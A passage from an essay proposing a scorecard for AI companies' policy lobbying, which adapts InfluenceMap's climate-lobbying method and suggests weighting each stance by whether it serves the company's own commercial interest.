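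InfluenceMap, a research group that grades companies' climate lobbying, uses a method that would help with the consistency test. The group compares a company's public statements, consultation responses and other records with benchmarks drawn from climate science, and scores the company's trade associations separately. A company that praises a treaty can't earn a top grade if its trade association lobbies against it. A similar method for AI companies would have identified the developers that kept quiet about SB 1047 while their trade groups lobbied against it.

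Neither method accounts for who profits. A scorecard could do this by grading a company's positions on individual clauses and noting whether each position would help or hurt the company relative to its rivals. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability shield would then count for more than its endorsement of SB 53, and a developer of closed models that defended the right to publish open weights would get more credit than Meta does for the same position.
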